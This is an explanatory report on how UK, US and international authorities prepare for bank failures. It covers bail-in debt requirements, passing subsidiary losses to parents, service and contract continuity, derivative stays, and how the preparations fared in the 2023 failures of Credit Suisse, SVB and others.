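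US banks have tried to solve the problem with secured support agreements, which are binding contracts that require a company in the group to send capital and cash to subsidiaries that need them in a crisis. Industry groups told the agencies that such agreements reduced the need to place resources in each subsidiary. The agencies replied that the agreements were untested and an "imperfect substitute", partly because several authorities might be counting on the same money. The agencies seem right, particularly about foreign subsidiaries, because a local official can check what a subsidiary holds today but not whether its parent will be able to keep a promise during a crisis.

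Some British banks made a similar request during the 2026 review, asking that their ring-fenced banks be allowed to fund the rest of the group without holding capital against the risk. They said the ring-fenced banks had surplus cash and smaller competitors faced no such restriction. Others worried that the change would undermine depositors' confidence. HM Treasury refused because the change would make the ring-fenced banks and the rest of their groups more dependent on each other, and would make it harder to keep core services going in a failure.

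Suppose the retail bank in the imaginary group had collected another 20 of deposits and lent them to the trading company, replacing the 20 from outsiders. After a loss of 35, the retail bank would lose 5, or half its capital. After a loss of 40, it would lose all 10.

The refusal costs the banks money. Research cited by the Treasury found that retail deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than market funding between 2010 and 2019, so replacing £10 billion of market funding with deposits would have saved a group around £70 million a year. But deposits are cheap partly because most retail customers are insured and have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money, so part of the saving would come from letting the trading business benefit from that insurance.

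## How is the money for an orderly failure put in place beforehand?

A failing bank needs both capital and cash. Capital absorbs its losses, and enough must remain for the bank to reopen with assets worth more than its debts. Cash lets it pay depositors, suppliers and trading partners when they ask. A bail-in restores capital but brings in no cash. Large banks prepare for losses by selling long-term debt years in advance. They prepare for withdrawals mostly by relying on forecasts and on assets they could sell or pledge.

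### Debt that can become capital

Banks must hold capital, most of it equity, but losses will have used up much of it by the time a bank fails. The Federal Reserve's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, Long-Term Debt, and Clean Holding Company Requirements* (2017) explains that a failed group therefore needs a new source of capital to operate again. Long-term debt can provide it because investors have already handed over the money, and a bail-in frees the bank from repaying it.

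The debt is still there when the bank fails. More equity would absorb the same losses, but equity starts to shrink with the bank's first losses, and the managers of a weakening bank may keep operating until little equity is left. Under the international standard, the FSB expects a bank to meet at least a third of its requirement with debt. The Federal Reserve went further and set a separate minimum for debt.

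Most of what a bank owes is unsuitable for this purpose. The FSB's *View the Standard* (2015) limits eligible debt in principle to stable, long-term claims that investors cannot call in on demand or at short notice. The UK conditions, set out by the Bank of England (2025), are more detailed:

- The debt must have at least a year to run before investors can first ask for repayment.
- It must have no collateral or guarantee behind it.
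- Its value must not depend on derivatives.
- The bank must not own the debt itself or have lent investors the money to buy it.
- If foreign law governs the debt, the bank must show that a write-down would be effective under that law.

The debt must also rank below the bank's ordinary business debts. Suppose a bondholder and a computer supplier rank equally, and the authority cancels the bond but pays the supplier in full. In a liquidation the two would have shared the loss, so the bondholder could claim compensation for the difference. Most large UK groups avoid this by issuing the debt from a holding company that owes very little to anyone else. The holding company's non-qualifying debts may not exceed 5% of its loss-absorbing resources. A building society may not be able to have a holding company, so it writes the lower ranking into the debt contract instead.

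Banks must check these conditions for every bond they issue. In its 2024 tests, the Bank of England found that the major banks interpreted the requirement for independent legal advice in different ways, and that several needed to improve their data on the bonds.

### How much is enough?

The international standard, TLAC, applies to the banks that the FSB considers globally systemic. It took effect in two steps, in 2019 and 2022 (FSB, 2015). Since 2022, a bank's equity and eligible debt together must be at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 6.75% of its total leverage exposure. Risk-weighted assets count a safe government bond for little or nothing and a risky loan for much more. Total leverage exposure counts nearly everything at full value, including some commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, so the second minimum guards against errors in the risk weights.

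A hypothetical group has risk-weighted assets of 1,000, equity of 120 and bail-in debt of 80. Its equity and bail-in debt total 200, or 20% of its risk-weighted assets, so it passes the first test, leaving aside the capital buffers that banks must hold on top. If its leverage exposure were 3,000, the second test would require 202.5 and the group would just fail.

The group now loses 90, and the authority steps in while it still has 30 of equity. Converting all the debt into shares raises equity to 110, or 11% if the risk-weighted assets have not changed. A loss of 160 is a different matter:

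| | Loss of 90 | Loss of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity left before the bail-in | 30 | None |
| Debt cancelled to cover the remaining loss | None | 40 |
| Debt converted into shares | 80 | 40 |
| Equity afterwards | 110 (11%) | 40 (4%) |

The group is solvent in both cases, but after the larger loss it has too little capital to operate. The lowest minimum capital requirement among UK banks with a bail-in strategy is 8% of risk-weighted assets. The group would need another 40 to reach that level. The authority would have to impose losses on creditors it had hoped to spare, find a buyer quickly or ask for public money.

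When all the debt is used, equity afterwards is 200 minus the loss, so this group can get back to 8% only if it loses 120 or less. An authority setting a requirement has to decide how large a loss to prepare for and how much capital the bank should have when it reopens.

### The UK calculation

The Bank of England bases MREL on a bank's existing minimum capital requirement. Under its policy in force since January 2026, MREL is the sum of a loss absorption amount, normally equal to that minimum, and a recapitalisation amount of the same size. A bank with a bail-in strategy must therefore usually hold twice its minimum capital in equity and eligible debt. Globally systemic banks must also meet the two international minimums if these are higher.

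The Bank of England's *Our approach to MREL disclosure* (2026) gives the figures for each bank, including these:

| Bank | Measured against | Minimum capital | MREL | MREL plus buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Risk-weighted assets | 12.8% | 25.5% | 30.5% |
| Lloyds | Risk-weighted assets | 10.5% | 21.0% | 25.3% |
| Yorkshire Building Society | Risk-weighted assets | 8.0% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
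| Investec | Risk-weighted assets | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Nationwide | Leverage exposure | 3.25% | 6.50% | 7.54% |
| Standard Chartered | Leverage exposure | 3.25% | 6.75% | 7.63% |

If Barclays held exactly the amount in the last column, it could take losses equal to about 17.7% of its risk-weighted assets and a full bail-in would still restore its minimum. It would then have no buffer against further losses, while customers and trading partners would be watching it closely. The Bank of England expects to lower a bank's MREL after a resolution, so that the bank is not immediately in breach and can rebuild its debt over time. If the bank failed again soon afterwards, there would be much less debt to convert.

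Investec's requirement equals its minimum capital because the bank is still in transition. It must meet an interim requirement from January 2028 and the full one from January 2032. Banks that grow large enough for a bail-in strategy normally get about three years' notice and then six years to build up the debt, and the Bank of England can allow up to two more years. A long transition makes the debt easier to sell at a reasonable price, but the bank is already large and could fail before it has built up the debt.

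Banks with a transfer strategy need no debt beyond their minimum capital. If one fails, the Bank of England can require the industry-funded deposit insurance scheme to pay for recapitalising it. Leeds Building Society, Metro Bank and OSB Group moved from bail-in to transfer under the new policy. If one of them fails, other banks may now bear some of the cost that its own bondholders would once have borne. The Bank of England does not count on payments from the scheme when it sets MREL for bail-in banks.

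From 2027, the Bank of England intends to stop publishing each bank's MREL and rely on the banks' own disclosures.

### The US debt requirement

The largest US groups must meet one minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity and another for long-term debt alone. The debt must be unsecured and "plain vanilla", meaning it has no unusual features that could complicate a bankruptcy. Each minimum has a version based on risk-weighted assets and one based on leverage exposure.

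The leverage versions became easier to meet on 1 April 2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, a group must now have long-term debt equal to 2.5% of its total leverage exposure plus a buffer. The 2.5% is the basic 3% leverage requirement minus half a percentage point, because a group is expected to have shrunk by the time it needs recapitalising. The buffer used to be 2% for every group, but is now half of a capital surcharge that rises with the group's importance to the financial system. A group with a 2% surcharge would need debt worth 3.5% of its exposure, down from 4.5%.

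Federal Reserve staff explained the change in a memo to the board, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025). Because a leverage requirement treats all assets alike, it makes safe, low-profit business such as trading US government bonds relatively expensive. The staff wanted the leverage requirement to serve as a backstop to the risk-based rules, but found that it was often the stricter of the two. They estimated that the change would reduce required loss-absorbing capacity across the largest groups by about 5% and required long-term debt by about 16%.

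The staff acknowledged that this "could modestly reduce" the resources available in a bankruptcy. A 16% cut in the required debt seems more than modest, since that debt's main purpose is to pay for a failure, though groups may choose to keep more than required. Some commenters on the proposal thought it would weaken the capital rules without helping the government bond market.

### Passing a subsidiary's losses up to its parent

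Investors lend to the holding company, but losses usually arise in its subsidiaries. A subsidiary therefore takes on internal debt, borrowing from its parent on terms that let an authority cancel the loan or turn it into shares while the subsidiary stays open.

In the invented group, suppose the parent has put 50 of equity into a trading subsidiary and 70 into a retail bank. It has also lent the trading subsidiary 70 of the 80 it raised from bondholders and kept the other 10. The trading subsidiary then incurs the whole loss of 90.

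1. The loss wipes out the subsidiary's 50 of equity and leaves it 40 short.
2. The authority cancels the internal loan of 70. The subsidiary now has 30 of equity and keeps trading.
3. The parent has lost its loan of 70, and its shares in the subsidiary have fallen in value from 50 to 30. The loss of 90 has moved up to the parent, whose own equity falls from 120 to 30.
4. The authority puts the parent into resolution and converts its 80 of external debt, which brings the group's equity to 110.

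The retail bank is not involved. The subsidiary's outside creditors lose nothing and do not become its owners, because the parent is the only lender that takes a loss.

The Bank of England can order this write-down when an authority has already written down or converted the subsidiary's own capital instruments, or when the parent has entered resolution. In the first case, if the subsidiary belongs to a foreign group, the home authority must also agree, or raise no objection within 24 hours. The Federal Reserve has a similar power over the internal debt of foreign banks' US holding companies.

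The amount of internal debt is a compromise between protecting each subsidiary and keeping money free for wherever losses occur. The Bank of England generally sets an important subsidiary's requirement at 75% to 90% of what it would need as a separate group. The parent should keep the rest readily available, with no legal or practical barrier to sending it where needed. For a ring-fenced bank's part of the group, the starting point is 90%, since the ring-fence is supposed to make the bank less dependent on the rest of the group. If a group consists almost entirely of one main subsidiary, the figure is 100%.

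The Bank of England planned to review the figure for ring-fenced banks in the second half of 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BoE Dear CFO letter on preparation for the third resolvability assessment* (2026). The Bank may ask banks to show how easily they could use the money held elsewhere in the group. A lower figure would help a group whose losses arose outside the ring-fence, but the ring-fenced bank would have to rely more on its parent's promises.

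### Cash after the bail-in

Cash is harder than debt to arrange years ahead, because the amount needed depends on how quickly customers withdraw their money. The UK sets no separate minimum for cash in resolution, so whether a bank has enough depends largely on whether it can borrow.

A bank can borrow only against assets that it has not already pledged and is free to transfer. In 2022–23 the Bank of England asked the major banks for details of such assets, including loans that it does not normally accept as collateral. Some banks struggled to answer in time and, for some portfolios, to identify legal terms that might prevent a transfer. Such a bank may own plenty of good loans but be unable to turn them into cash when it needs to.

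Under the 2019 guidance from the Federal Reserve and FDIC, each large US group has to estimate how much capital and cash its material entities would need after the parent filed for bankruptcy. The agencies call these amounts the resolution capital execution need and the resolution liquidity execution need. The group separately estimates how much capital and cash it should hold in advance and where in the group it should hold them.

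The cash estimate has to allow for timing. For example, a subsidiary that pays out 30 in the first week and collects 20 in the third needs 30 at the start, even though its net outflow is only 10. It also needs enough for everyday business, and cash held by a sister company abroad may not reach it in time. The group repeats this calculation for each entity, with assumptions about withdrawals, the prices its assets would fetch and the cost of unwinding its derivatives.

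### When should the parent file for bankruptcy?

A US parent has to send this money to its subsidiaries before it goes bankrupt, and its creditors could argue in court that it gave away assets that should have gone to them. The secured support agreement is meant to prevent that dispute. While the group is healthy, the parent typically moves much of its spare cash and securities into an intermediate holding company. The parent and that company then pledge assets to back their promise of support. This gives the subsidiaries a secured claim, which is harder for the parent's creditors to challenge than a last-minute gift.

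The agreement works only if the parent files while enough money is left. Groups therefore compare their remaining resources with the estimated need, and build this comparison into the triggers for directors to act. Suppose the intermediate holding company has 60 and is losing 5 a day. If the group estimates that its subsidiaries will need 45, the parent should file after three days. If the estimate is 55, it should file after one day.

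An error in either direction could be harmful. If the estimate is 45 and the subsidiaries need 55, the parent files too late and they are 10 short. If the estimate is too high, the parent may file for bankruptcy a week before it would have found a buyer or markets would have calmed. In Britain, the authorities decide when a bank enters resolution, but in the US plans the parent's directors decide when to file, and a model can strongly influence the timing.

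The Federal Reserve and FDIC explored the first kind of error in a shortfall exercise they set Citigroup for its 2025 plan. They were concerned that a group entering bankruptcy with too few resources might have to interrupt critical operations, and that the disruption could spread through the US financial system. They concluded that Citigroup could find further resources after filing for bankruptcy and pass them down to its subsidiaries.

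The options named in the agencies' letter to Citigroup are better at raising cash than capital. Borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window brings in cash but adds an equal debt, so it adds no capital. Banks can use the window but securities companies cannot, so it may not help the subsidiary that needs the money. Delaying non-critical payments saves cash for a while, but the group still owes the money. Selling assets faster brings in cash and can raise the capital ratio by shrinking the business, but a rushed sale may cause a loss that reduces capital. A subsidiary short of capital would therefore be harder to help than one short only of cash.

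### How reliable are the estimates?

Gould thinks these estimates rest too heavily on assumptions to have so much influence. He wants the agencies to give them sound legal and analytical foundations or, preferably, to abolish them.

The agencies' tests partly address this objection. Citigroup's systems could not handle changed assumptions in the review of its 2023 plan, but the later exercise suggests that they now can. Directors would need that ability to get new figures every day as a crisis developed. Still, a system that recalculates correctly can give a bad answer if depositors leave twice as fast as anyone assumed. Modellers can check an ordinary loan-loss model against thousands of past defaults, but they have no comparable records for these estimates because no group of this size has gone through the planned kind of bankruptcy.

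Abolishing them would not remove the guesswork. Directors would still have to decide when to file and guess how much their subsidiaries needed, without having practised the calculation. The fixed requirements for debt also rest on assumptions. The UK formula, for example, assumes that a failing bank's losses will not greatly exceed its minimum capital. The objection is stronger against using a single estimate as a strict limit. In the 2024 tests, some UK banks modelled a central case and at least two others to show how the result changed with the assumptions. A US group could do the same with its filing triggers to show its directors how many days the decision might move if the central estimate were wrong.

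## How are services and contracts kept running through a failure?

A bank can come out of a bail-in with enough capital and cash and still be unable to serve its customers. A software supplier's contract may let the supplier leave if the bank enters resolution. The people who run the bank's computers may leave for safer jobs. A payment system may suspend the bank to protect its other members, and trading partners may close out their derivatives with it, as many of Lehman's did.

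The bank has to arrange most of its operational continuity in advance, because once a supplier doubts that the bank will pay its bills, it has little reason to agree to stricter terms.

### Mapping what a payment needs

British banks follow the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021), which starts with critical services, the ones a bank needs to provide its critical functions and core business lines. The bank must identify these services and record who provides each one, under which contract, at what price, and with which computers, buildings and licences.

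Suppose a customer of an imaginary bank uses its app to pay £500 in rent. The payment passes through several links, and a different requirement protects each one:

| Link | What could break it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The customer logs in to the app | The software supplier ends its contract | A contract that stays valid in resolution as long as the bank pays |
| The bank's ledger takes £500 from the account | The group company that runs the computers runs out of cash | A reserve worth at least two months of that company's fixed costs |
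| Staff release payments that the system has held for checks | They resign | Plans to keep staff in key jobs available |
| The computers run in a data centre leased by another group company | The bank loses the right to use it | Proof of continued access, or a lease in the bank's own name |
| A payment system carries the instruction to the landlord's bank | The system suspends the bank | A contingency plan, with a back-up provider where one exists |
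| The bank settles what it owes the landlord's bank | The system asks for more cash or collateral than the bank has ready | An advance estimate of what the system might demand |

The Prudential Regulation Authority's policy sets the protections for the app, the ledger, the staff and the data centre. The Bank of England's *Statement of Policy on Continuity of Access to Financial Market Infrastructure* (2019) sets those for the payment system and settlement.

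Banks commonly keep this information in a service catalogue, which they must update at least once a year and after any major change. In its 2024 assessment, the Bank of England told banks to make their catalogues easy to understand, because the users in a failure would include officials and a bail-in administrator who had never seen them before. It also found that some banks had gone beyond the minimum and mapped all their contracts with outside suppliers. This takes more work but reduces the risk that a bank overlooks a supplier because someone wrongly classed it as unimportant.

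### Service companies and the money to run them

A bank can run a critical service itself, buy it from another company in its group, or buy it from an outside supplier. Since September 2017, Barclays has used a shared service company, Barclays Execution Services, to provide technology, operations and support to businesses across the group, according to Barclays' *Our readiness for resolution* (2024). If one of those businesses fails or the group sells it, the service company can keep serving the others.

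But the service company depends on its customers' fees. If the failed group shrinks, it needs fewer services, while the service company still has to pay its rent and most of its staff. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects such a company to have liquid resources worth at least a sixth of the annual fixed overheads of the critical services it provides.

For example, a service company with fixed overheads of 60 a year would need a reserve of 10. That would cover its overheads for two months if its customers stopped paying, or four if they kept paying half. A reorganisation can easily take longer, so the bank has to work through several severe scenarios and add to the reserve if the minimum would not be enough. The scenarios should include late payments from the group and the cost of retention bonuses or redundancy payments. In 2024 the Bank of England found that some banks had looked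 at scenarios only in isolation.

The reserve must be available to the service company immediately, and the bank cannot also count it towards its ordinary liquidity requirements. If the company serves a ring-fenced bank, it cannot keep the money with a part of the group outside the ring-fence, since that part might fail.

The rules also require the service company to keep to its agreement with the bank if another group company gets into trouble, and to set its charges on the terms unrelated companies would agree. Its senior staff should not have major duties elsewhere in the group that would take priority in a crisis. If it is a separate company, it should employ the managers who run its services and pay most of their salaries.

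Barclays (2025) describes similar arrangements in the public part of its US resolution plan. Its service companies may not stop or suspend a service because a US affiliate has become insolvent. Barclays also holds working capital to pay for the services it would need during the resolution. This protects suppliers much as advance payment would, but Barclays would not lose the money if a supplier failed first.

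### Contracts with outside suppliers

The authorities' powers over companies in the group may not reach an independent software supplier, particularly one abroad, so the bank has to secure continued service through the contract. A resolution-resilient contract stays in force, on the same terms and at the same price, when the bank or another company in its group enters resolution. The supplier can still end the contract if the bank does not pay, which is reasonable because few suppliers would sign otherwise.

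Barclays' version bars a supplier from ending, suspending or changing a service because of a resolution unless the resolution authority agrees in writing or bills remain unpaid for an extended period. It also lets Barclays transfer its rights under the contract to certain other parties, which it might need to do if it sold part of its business.

In 2024 the Bank of England found that a number of Barclays' service contracts lacked such terms. Through improvements to its internal processes in 2022 and 2023 and its yearly risk assessment of outside suppliers, Barclays had identified several more critical suppliers whose contracts did not have the protective clauses. The fault therefore began in the mapping of critical suppliers, because a bank can leave even an excellent standard clause out of a contract it has not marked as critical.

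If the clause is missing, the supplier might still stay, because a failed bank that has just received new capital may be a valuable customer. But the supplier could threaten to leave unless the bank pays a higher price or pays in advance, and the bank might have only a weekend to find a replacement. If the contract were for fraud checks on payments, the bank might have to pay whatever the supplier asked or process payments without the checks.

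To fix the problem, Barclays had to renegotiate each contract. It planned to finish by the end of 2024 and also began a broader review of its suppliers. Barclays maintained that it met the operational continuity objective even before the renegotiations were finished. The Bank of England found only an area for further enhancement, which is compatible with that claim.

The Bank of England reported that in a minority of cases critical suppliers had refused to add the clauses to their contracts. It asked banks to make a specific plan for each of these contracts. A bank might arrange another supplier, learn to run the service itself or wait until the contract comes up for renewal, when the bank has more bargaining power. All of these take time, and a small bank dealing with a very large technology company may have little bargaining power even at renewal.

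### Access to payment and clearing systems

Payment systems are harder to bind by contract because they have to protect all their members. If one member cannot pay what it owes at the end of the day, the others may bear the loss. The same applies to clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller in a trade and guarantee it to both. The Bank of England accepts that these organisations may keep some discretion to end a bank's membership, so it asks banks only to take all reasonable steps to keep their access.

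The bank first lists every payment, clearing, settlement and custody provider it uses. Some banks connect to a system directly, while others pay an intermediary bank, which may have its own reasons to withdraw. The bank must know each provider's membership conditions and how those conditions might change if the bank came under stress or entered resolution.

For each critical provider, the bank then records how the provider could limit or end the bank's access, and how the bank would respond. It must estimate how much extra cash or collateral the provider might require, including during the day and before processing any payments. It must also model how its own clients might behave. For example, if large companies rushed to move their money out on Monday morning, the bank would have more payments to make on the day when the payment system was most likely to require cash in advance.

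A payment system that requires another 5 in collateral from a bank is better protected, but the bank then has 5 less to meet withdrawals, which can make its problem worse.

If a provider might refuse access, the bank should consider arranging an alternative. Sometimes none exists, or keeping a second connection is too expensive or legally difficult. A back-up provider must also be willing to accept business from a bank that has just failed, so the bank must judge how credible the arrangement is.

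Barclays considers that its arrangements with all its critical providers would help it keep access to their services. It bases this view on the providers' answers to a standard FSB questionnaire and on its own discussions with them. These are useful evidence of what the providers expect to do, but they do not bind them. Barclays has also tested its contingency plans with a scenario exercise and communication rehearsals. In the United States, it has asked selected systems what they would expect from a member under stress, and has written a plan for dealing with each of the main ones.

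The Bank of England found no material problems with access at any of the eight major banks in 2024, but it did not examine access in detail. The current assessment does not include a timed test of access either.

### Stays on closing out financial contracts

When a bank fails, its trading partners can choose which derivatives to terminate, and their choices may hurt the bank. Suppose a bank has an interest-rate contract with dealer A that is worth 10 to it, and an opposite contract with dealer B on which it owes 10. When interest rates change, the bank gains on one contract what it loses on the other, so it takes no risk on rates. If B terminates, the bank has to pay 10 at once. A has no reason to terminate, because it would then have to pay the bank 10. How much the bank eventually collects from A therefore depends on future interest rates. In practice the bank would already have given B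 collateral for much of the debt, but it would still lose the contract that offset its risk.

A stay temporarily prevents a failing bank's trading partner from using its right to terminate a contract. The Bank of England can impose one in a resolution, and can also suspend payments, deliveries and the right to seize collateral. Under the FSB standard, once the stay ends, the partner should not be able to terminate just because the bank entered resolution, if the bank is still meeting its obligations under the contract.

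A British bank's subsidiaries may have contracts that allow termination if the parent enters resolution, so these contracts need the same protection. The Bank of England can impose a stay on them too.

However, an American court might not enforce a British stay on a contract governed by New York law, so British banks add a term in which the trading partner agrees to recognise one. At the end of 2023, Barclays had dealt with the risk of early termination in 99.9% of its UK companies' relevant foreign-law contracts. This suggests the work is nearly finished, although the percentage does not show how much money the remaining contracts involve.

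Large banks have thousands of trading partners, so amending each contract separately would be slow. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, worked with the FSB and regulators to create a protocol that amends many contracts together. A firm signs up once, and the new terms apply to its relevant contracts with every other firm that has signed.

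Barclays uses two of these protocols, from 2015 and 2018, to comply with US rules. They do two things:

- Trading partners accept the limits on termination that already apply when the FDIC takes over a bank or uses its separate power to resolve a holding company.
- They give up certain rights to terminate because a related company has become insolvent. Otherwise the parent's bankruptcy could end contracts at subsidiaries that were still open.

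The contract terms therefore achieve in the United States what a British authority could partly achieve with its legal powers. If a trading partner refuses to sign the protocol, Barclays cannot make new trades of this kind with it until the two agree equivalent terms. Firms that want to keep trading with large banks have a strong reason to accept.

A stay does not prevent a trading partner from terminating if the subsidiary itself fails to pay. It also cannot make anyone enter a new trade, and partners may let their existing contracts run out. Letting contracts run out can be useful, as in Barclays' US plan, which assumes that its American securities company would close trades by agreement or let them mature while moving customers' accounts elsewhere. The stays would give the company time to do this gradually instead of facing most of its terminations in the same week.

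### Services for a business that the bank sells

A bank may have to sell part of its business to fix the cause of its failure, but the buyer may not be able to run that part from the first day. Suppose the imaginary bank sells its credit card business. The buyer gets the customers and their debts, but the seller's service company still runs the card system and the call centre. Under a transitional service agreement, the seller's company keeps providing these services while the buyer moves the business to its own systems.

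Nobody can write the final agreement in advance, because the bank doesn't yet know what it will sell or to whom. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects banks to keep the material for it ready, including a current map of services, measurable service standards and clear prices. For instance, if the service company has always undercharged the card business, a buyer could overpay for that business and discover the true cost of its services only after the sale.

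A sale can also end a business's rights under contracts with outside suppliers. A software licence may cover only companies in the seller's group, so the card business would lose the right to use the software on the day of the sale. Contracts should therefore let a business keep using a service for a reasonable period after it leaves the group.

Smith's letter asks the major banks to list every source of information they use to draft one of these agreements for the current UK assessment, and to explain who approved the draft. In a separate one-week exercise, the banks must supply the documents behind a sample of its contents, such as extracts from the service catalogue. Officials can then check whether a bank drew on reliable records or had staff assemble the answers by hand.

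A group can reduce the need for such an agreement by giving a business its own service company. Barclays' US plan treats its American card-issuing bank as a business that Barclays could sell along with the company that provides the bank's services. The plan also examines how hedge funds, which may need to leave quickly, could move their accounts to other banks. This could spare them the long wait that Lehman's London clients had.

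### Leaving a technology supplier

The rules described so far keep suppliers working for a bank that has failed. Financial firms must also prepare for a supplier that fails, withdraws a service or becomes too unreliable to use while the firm itself is healthy.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. Contracts for these services must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves to another supplier or takes over the work itself.

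In the UK, a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. In its outsourcing policy of March 2021, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to plan how they would leave important suppliers, including suddenly if a supplier fails. The Bank of England applies similar expectations to payment systems and clearing houses. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes policy on outsourcing and third party risk management for FMIs* (2023), the Bank's policy for these firms covers business continuity and exit plans. This matters to banks because the payment system in the rent example has its own technology suppliers.

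Some suppliers serve so many firms that individual banks' exit plans are not enough. If twenty banks planned to move to the same alternative, it might not have the capacity to take them all at once. The UK has a separate regime for critical third parties, in which the Treasury can designate such a supplier and bring it under the financial regulators' direct oversight. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 and require a designated supplier to prepare for an orderly end to its services. In December 2025 the Bank of England included critical third parties in its new framework for reviewing its rules, as A&O Shearman's *BoE statement on the review of rules for FMIs* (2025) reported.

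The EU act and the UK outsourcing policy have no separate exit rules for AI suppliers. But the act defines technology services broadly, to cover digital and data services that a firm receives on a continuing basis, so it appears to include paid access to an AI model that runs on its developer's computers. Whether a bank needs an exit strategy for the model depends on how the bank uses it. A bank would probably need one for a model that decides which customers' payments to block as suspected fraud, but not for a model that drafts advertisements.

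## Did the preparations work when banks failed in 2023?

Between March and May 2023, authorities in Switzerland, the United States and Britain dealt with five failing banks. They did not carry out any of the prepared plans as written, but parts of the preparation helped in all three countries.

| Bank | Plan beforehand | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | Bail-in at the parent company | Arranged a sale to UBS on 19 March |
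| Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) | Sale of the whole bank or its parts by the FDIC | Closed it on 10 March, guaranteed all deposits on 12 March, and sold its deposits and loans on 26 March |
| Signature Bank | None on file | Closed it and guaranteed all deposits on 12 March, and sold most of them a week later |
| First Republic | A plan that the FDIC was still reviewing | Closed it and sold it to JPMorgan Chase on 1 May |
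| SVB UK | Insolvency | Sold it to HSBC for £1 on 13 March |

The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) compares the plans with what happened and calls the failures the first real test of the international standard at a larger scale. The FSB was partly judging its own work, because it consulted the authorities that had handled the failures and its members approved the text. Its account of what happened is therefore more useful than its general verdict that the framework is sound.

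### Credit Suisse

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, began intensive crisis meetings with foreign authorities in the summer of 2022. In the first half of October, clients withdrew up to CHF 12–15 billion a day from Credit Suisse. The bank had CHF 230 billion of liquid assets and survived without borrowing from the central bank.

FINMA spent the next few months preparing a single-point-of-entry bail-in. It valued the bank in November 2022 and again in March 2023, drafted the legal order, and worked with British and US authorities on its effects abroad. At first it would have needed seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, but it reduced this to five.

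Withdrawals from Credit Suisse surged again on 15 March 2023, days after SVB failed. The Swiss National Bank provided CHF 50 billion of liquidity and announced with FINMA that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although it still had more capital than the rules required.

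The authorities had rejected nationalisation early on, which left two options that weekend:

| | Prepared bail-in | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| AT1 bondholders | Lose everything | Lost everything |
| Holders of over CHF 50 billion of bail-in bonds | Become the new owners | Kept their bonds |
| New central bank facilities | CHF 100 billion | Up to CHF 200 billion |
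| State guarantee against losses | None planned | CHF 9 billion, after UBS had lost the first CHF 5 billion |

Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds count towards a bank's capital and are written down in certain events set out in their terms. The bail-in would have let Credit Suisse reopen on Monday with core equity of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. FINMA said it would have carried out the bail-in if Credit Suisse and UBS had not reached an agreement that day.

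The government issued an emergency decree that prevented UBS and Credit Suisse shareholders from voting on the merger. Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion of liquidity support by the end of March, according to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*, and later repaid all of it. UBS ended the loss guarantee that August. The public lost no money on the liquidity support or the guarantee, but it bore the risk of losses for months.

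### Why did the Swiss authorities choose the sale?

The Swiss authorities thought a sale would restore confidence faster. They doubted that clients would return to Credit Suisse if it were recapitalised but stayed independent, and they feared that bondholders' losses would spread through markets already shaken by the US bank failures. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) says the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank.

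The doubt about clients was reasonable. When Credit Suisse failed, it had more capital than it needed but was short of cash and confidence. A capital ratio of 44% would have protected depositors against almost any plausible loss, but clients who no longer trusted the bank's business might still have left.

The fear about markets is harder to judge, because nobody can now observe what the bail-in would have done. A Swiss expert group interviewed representatives of foreign authorities and private institutions, and most of them considered the risk of a global financial crisis considerably less serious than the Swiss National Bank and the finance ministry did. But the interviewees did not have to make the decision.

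The bail-in also carried legal risk in the United States, where investors held a large share of the bonds. US law treats converting bonds into shares as a sale of securities, so Credit Suisse would have had to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, does not confirm exemptions in advance, and its staff thought a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures over a weekend. The FSB nevertheless found no remaining material obstacles. FINMA could probably have carried out the bail-in on time, but the bail-in could still have run into trouble under US securities law later.

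FINMA had also never planned to transfer all of Credit Suisse to a buyer in a resolution, because it considered the bank too large and complex. Such a transfer could have wiped out Credit Suisse's shareholders and imposed some losses on holders of its bail-in bonds before UBS took over. The government would still have needed an emergency decree to override UBS's shareholders, since no resolution regime gives an authority power over the investors of a healthy buyer.

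The preparations did help with the solution the authorities chose. Officials had already drafted a public liquidity backstop for banks in resolution, so the government could introduce one quickly by emergency law and use it to support the merger. Foreign authorities already knew Credit Suisse's condition and had seen the merger presented as an alternative. The bail-in plan also gave the Swiss authorities a fallback if UBS withdrew, and probably strengthened their position in the negotiations. Much of this was possible because the authorities had most of a year's warning.

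### The dispute over the written-down bonds

FINMA ordered the write-down of about CHF 16.5 billion of AT1 bonds as part of the sale. The bonds' total market value had been roughly CHF 5 billion on the Friday before. Their holders were angry because shareholders, who would rank behind them in a liquidation, still received CHF 3 billion.

In a test case on 1 October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked the order to write down Credit Suisse bonds. Some 3,000 investors had brought complaints, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). The court found that the event the bonds' terms required for a write-down had not occurred and that Credit Suisse had enough capital at the time. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the write-down also relied partly on an article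 of the emergency ordinance that the court held unconstitutional.

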